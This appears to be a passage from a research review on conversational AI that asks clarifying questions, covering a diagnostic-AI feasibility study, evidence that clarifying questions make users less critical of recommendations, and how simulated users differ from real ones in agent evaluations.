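*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, a system that leads the conversation instead of waiting for the user to volunteer information. AMIE, which Google built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, chatted with 100 patients in the days before an urgent-care appointment in Boston. It chose each question based on the possible diagnoses and the information still missing. Before suggesting any diagnoses, it summarised what it had understood and invited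 the patient to correct the summary.

Eight weeks later, the researchers looked up each patient's final diagnosis. It was on AMIE's list in 90% of cases and among the top three suggestions in 75%. Doctors who didn't know which list came from AMIE rated its diagnoses about as highly as those of the clinic's staff, although they found the staff's treatment plans more practical and cost-effective.

This is far better than the 66% to 73% in Bean and colleagues' conversations, but the difference doesn't show how much asking questions helped, mainly because no group of patients got a diagnosis from AMIE without its questions. AMIE also used a newer model, and its patients described their own symptoms. The study excluded emergencies, pregnancy and mental health problems. The clinic's staff saw AMIE's list before the appointment, which may have influenced the diagnosis later used as the right answer.

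The safety results also don't show how many hallucinations occurred. A doctor watched every chat and never had to stop one, but the rules for stopping concerned harm, distress and the patient's wishes. Supervisors were to correct any hallucinations with the patient afterwards, so a chat could contain a false statement without being stopped.

In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), people brought their own health questions to either an ordinary chatbot or one that actively asked for context, without knowing which was which. They rated the second as more helpful, more relevant and better tailored to their concerns. These ratings don't show whether its advice was more accurate.

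People may be less critical of an answer when they feel understood. In *Is That Clear?*, 180 people reviewed recommendations, some with planted errors. Those who had first answered clarifying questions accepted 52% of the faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39% for those who had answered none. They also accepted more of the sound recommendations (76% compared with 61%), so the questions made them less critical in general.

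At those rates, an assistant that asks questions has to make 25% fewer errors to keep the number of accepted errors the same (0.39 ÷ 0.52 = 0.75). The planted errors broke a requirement that the user could see on the screen, such as a one-week deadline for fitting a lock. False facts may be harder to catch. In a pilot with 21 people, six noticed a broken requirement and one noticed a false fact.

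### Simulated users and real ones

Nearly all experiments on clarification use simulated users, because recruiting people for thousands of conversations is slow and expensive. Bean and colleagues repeated their study with language models in place of the participants. The simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, almost twice as often as the real ones. They also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated users chose the right course of action or none did. Simulated users' scores on each scenario were weakly related to real users' scores for choosing the course of action, and unrelated for naming conditions.

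Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, made a similar comparison outside medicine. They had 451 people play airline and retail customers in 165 tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the customer service agent, and then gave the same tasks to 31 simulators. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. The people's messages differed noticeably from those of a typical simulator:

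| Share of the user's turns that were | People | GPT-4o as the user |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Uncertain | 7.3% | 14.6% |

Simulators also tended to supply names, order numbers and dates all at once, while a real customer might first say only that they need help with a return. More capable models weren't reliably better at playing users. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini how real customers behave, some features of its messages became more lifelike, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale.

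These tests would have a scoring problem even if their users were realistic. The automatic scoring compares the final state of a database with the expected one. People judged that 71% of the conversations it marked as failures had succeeded, and that a third of those it marked as successes had failed or only partly succeeded.

The choice of simulator can matter as much as the choice of method. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. Compared with real users recruited in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, simulators underestimated the agent's success on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. They were the worst substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American English.

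Simulated users can make clarifying questions look either less or more useful than they are. If the simulator gives every detail in its first message, the model has nothing left to ask about, so questions look less useful. Tests usually avoid this by instructing the simulator to hold details back until the model asks. But the simulator then answers each question about a hidden detail accurately and rarely acts impatient, which makes questions look more useful. When Pranav and colleagues let their simulated users stop answering partway through, the trained model's recovery of hidden details fell from 78.2% to 69.1%.

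*SimulatorArena* (2025), however, concludes that simulators can be an effective and cheap substitute for people in evaluating assistants. Pranav and colleagues trained their model entirely on simulated users, then tested it with 76 people in 456 sessions. The trained model asked fewer questions than the untrained version, took less of people's time, and produced images closer to the ones people were trying to describe. Training with simulated users can therefore teach a model to ask questions that work with real people, even if its scores with simulators are too high.

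Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking holds. In the four-arm test, only the dialogue arm needs a user to reply, so researchers could run the other three without recruiting anyone and spend the whole participant budget on the dialogue arm.
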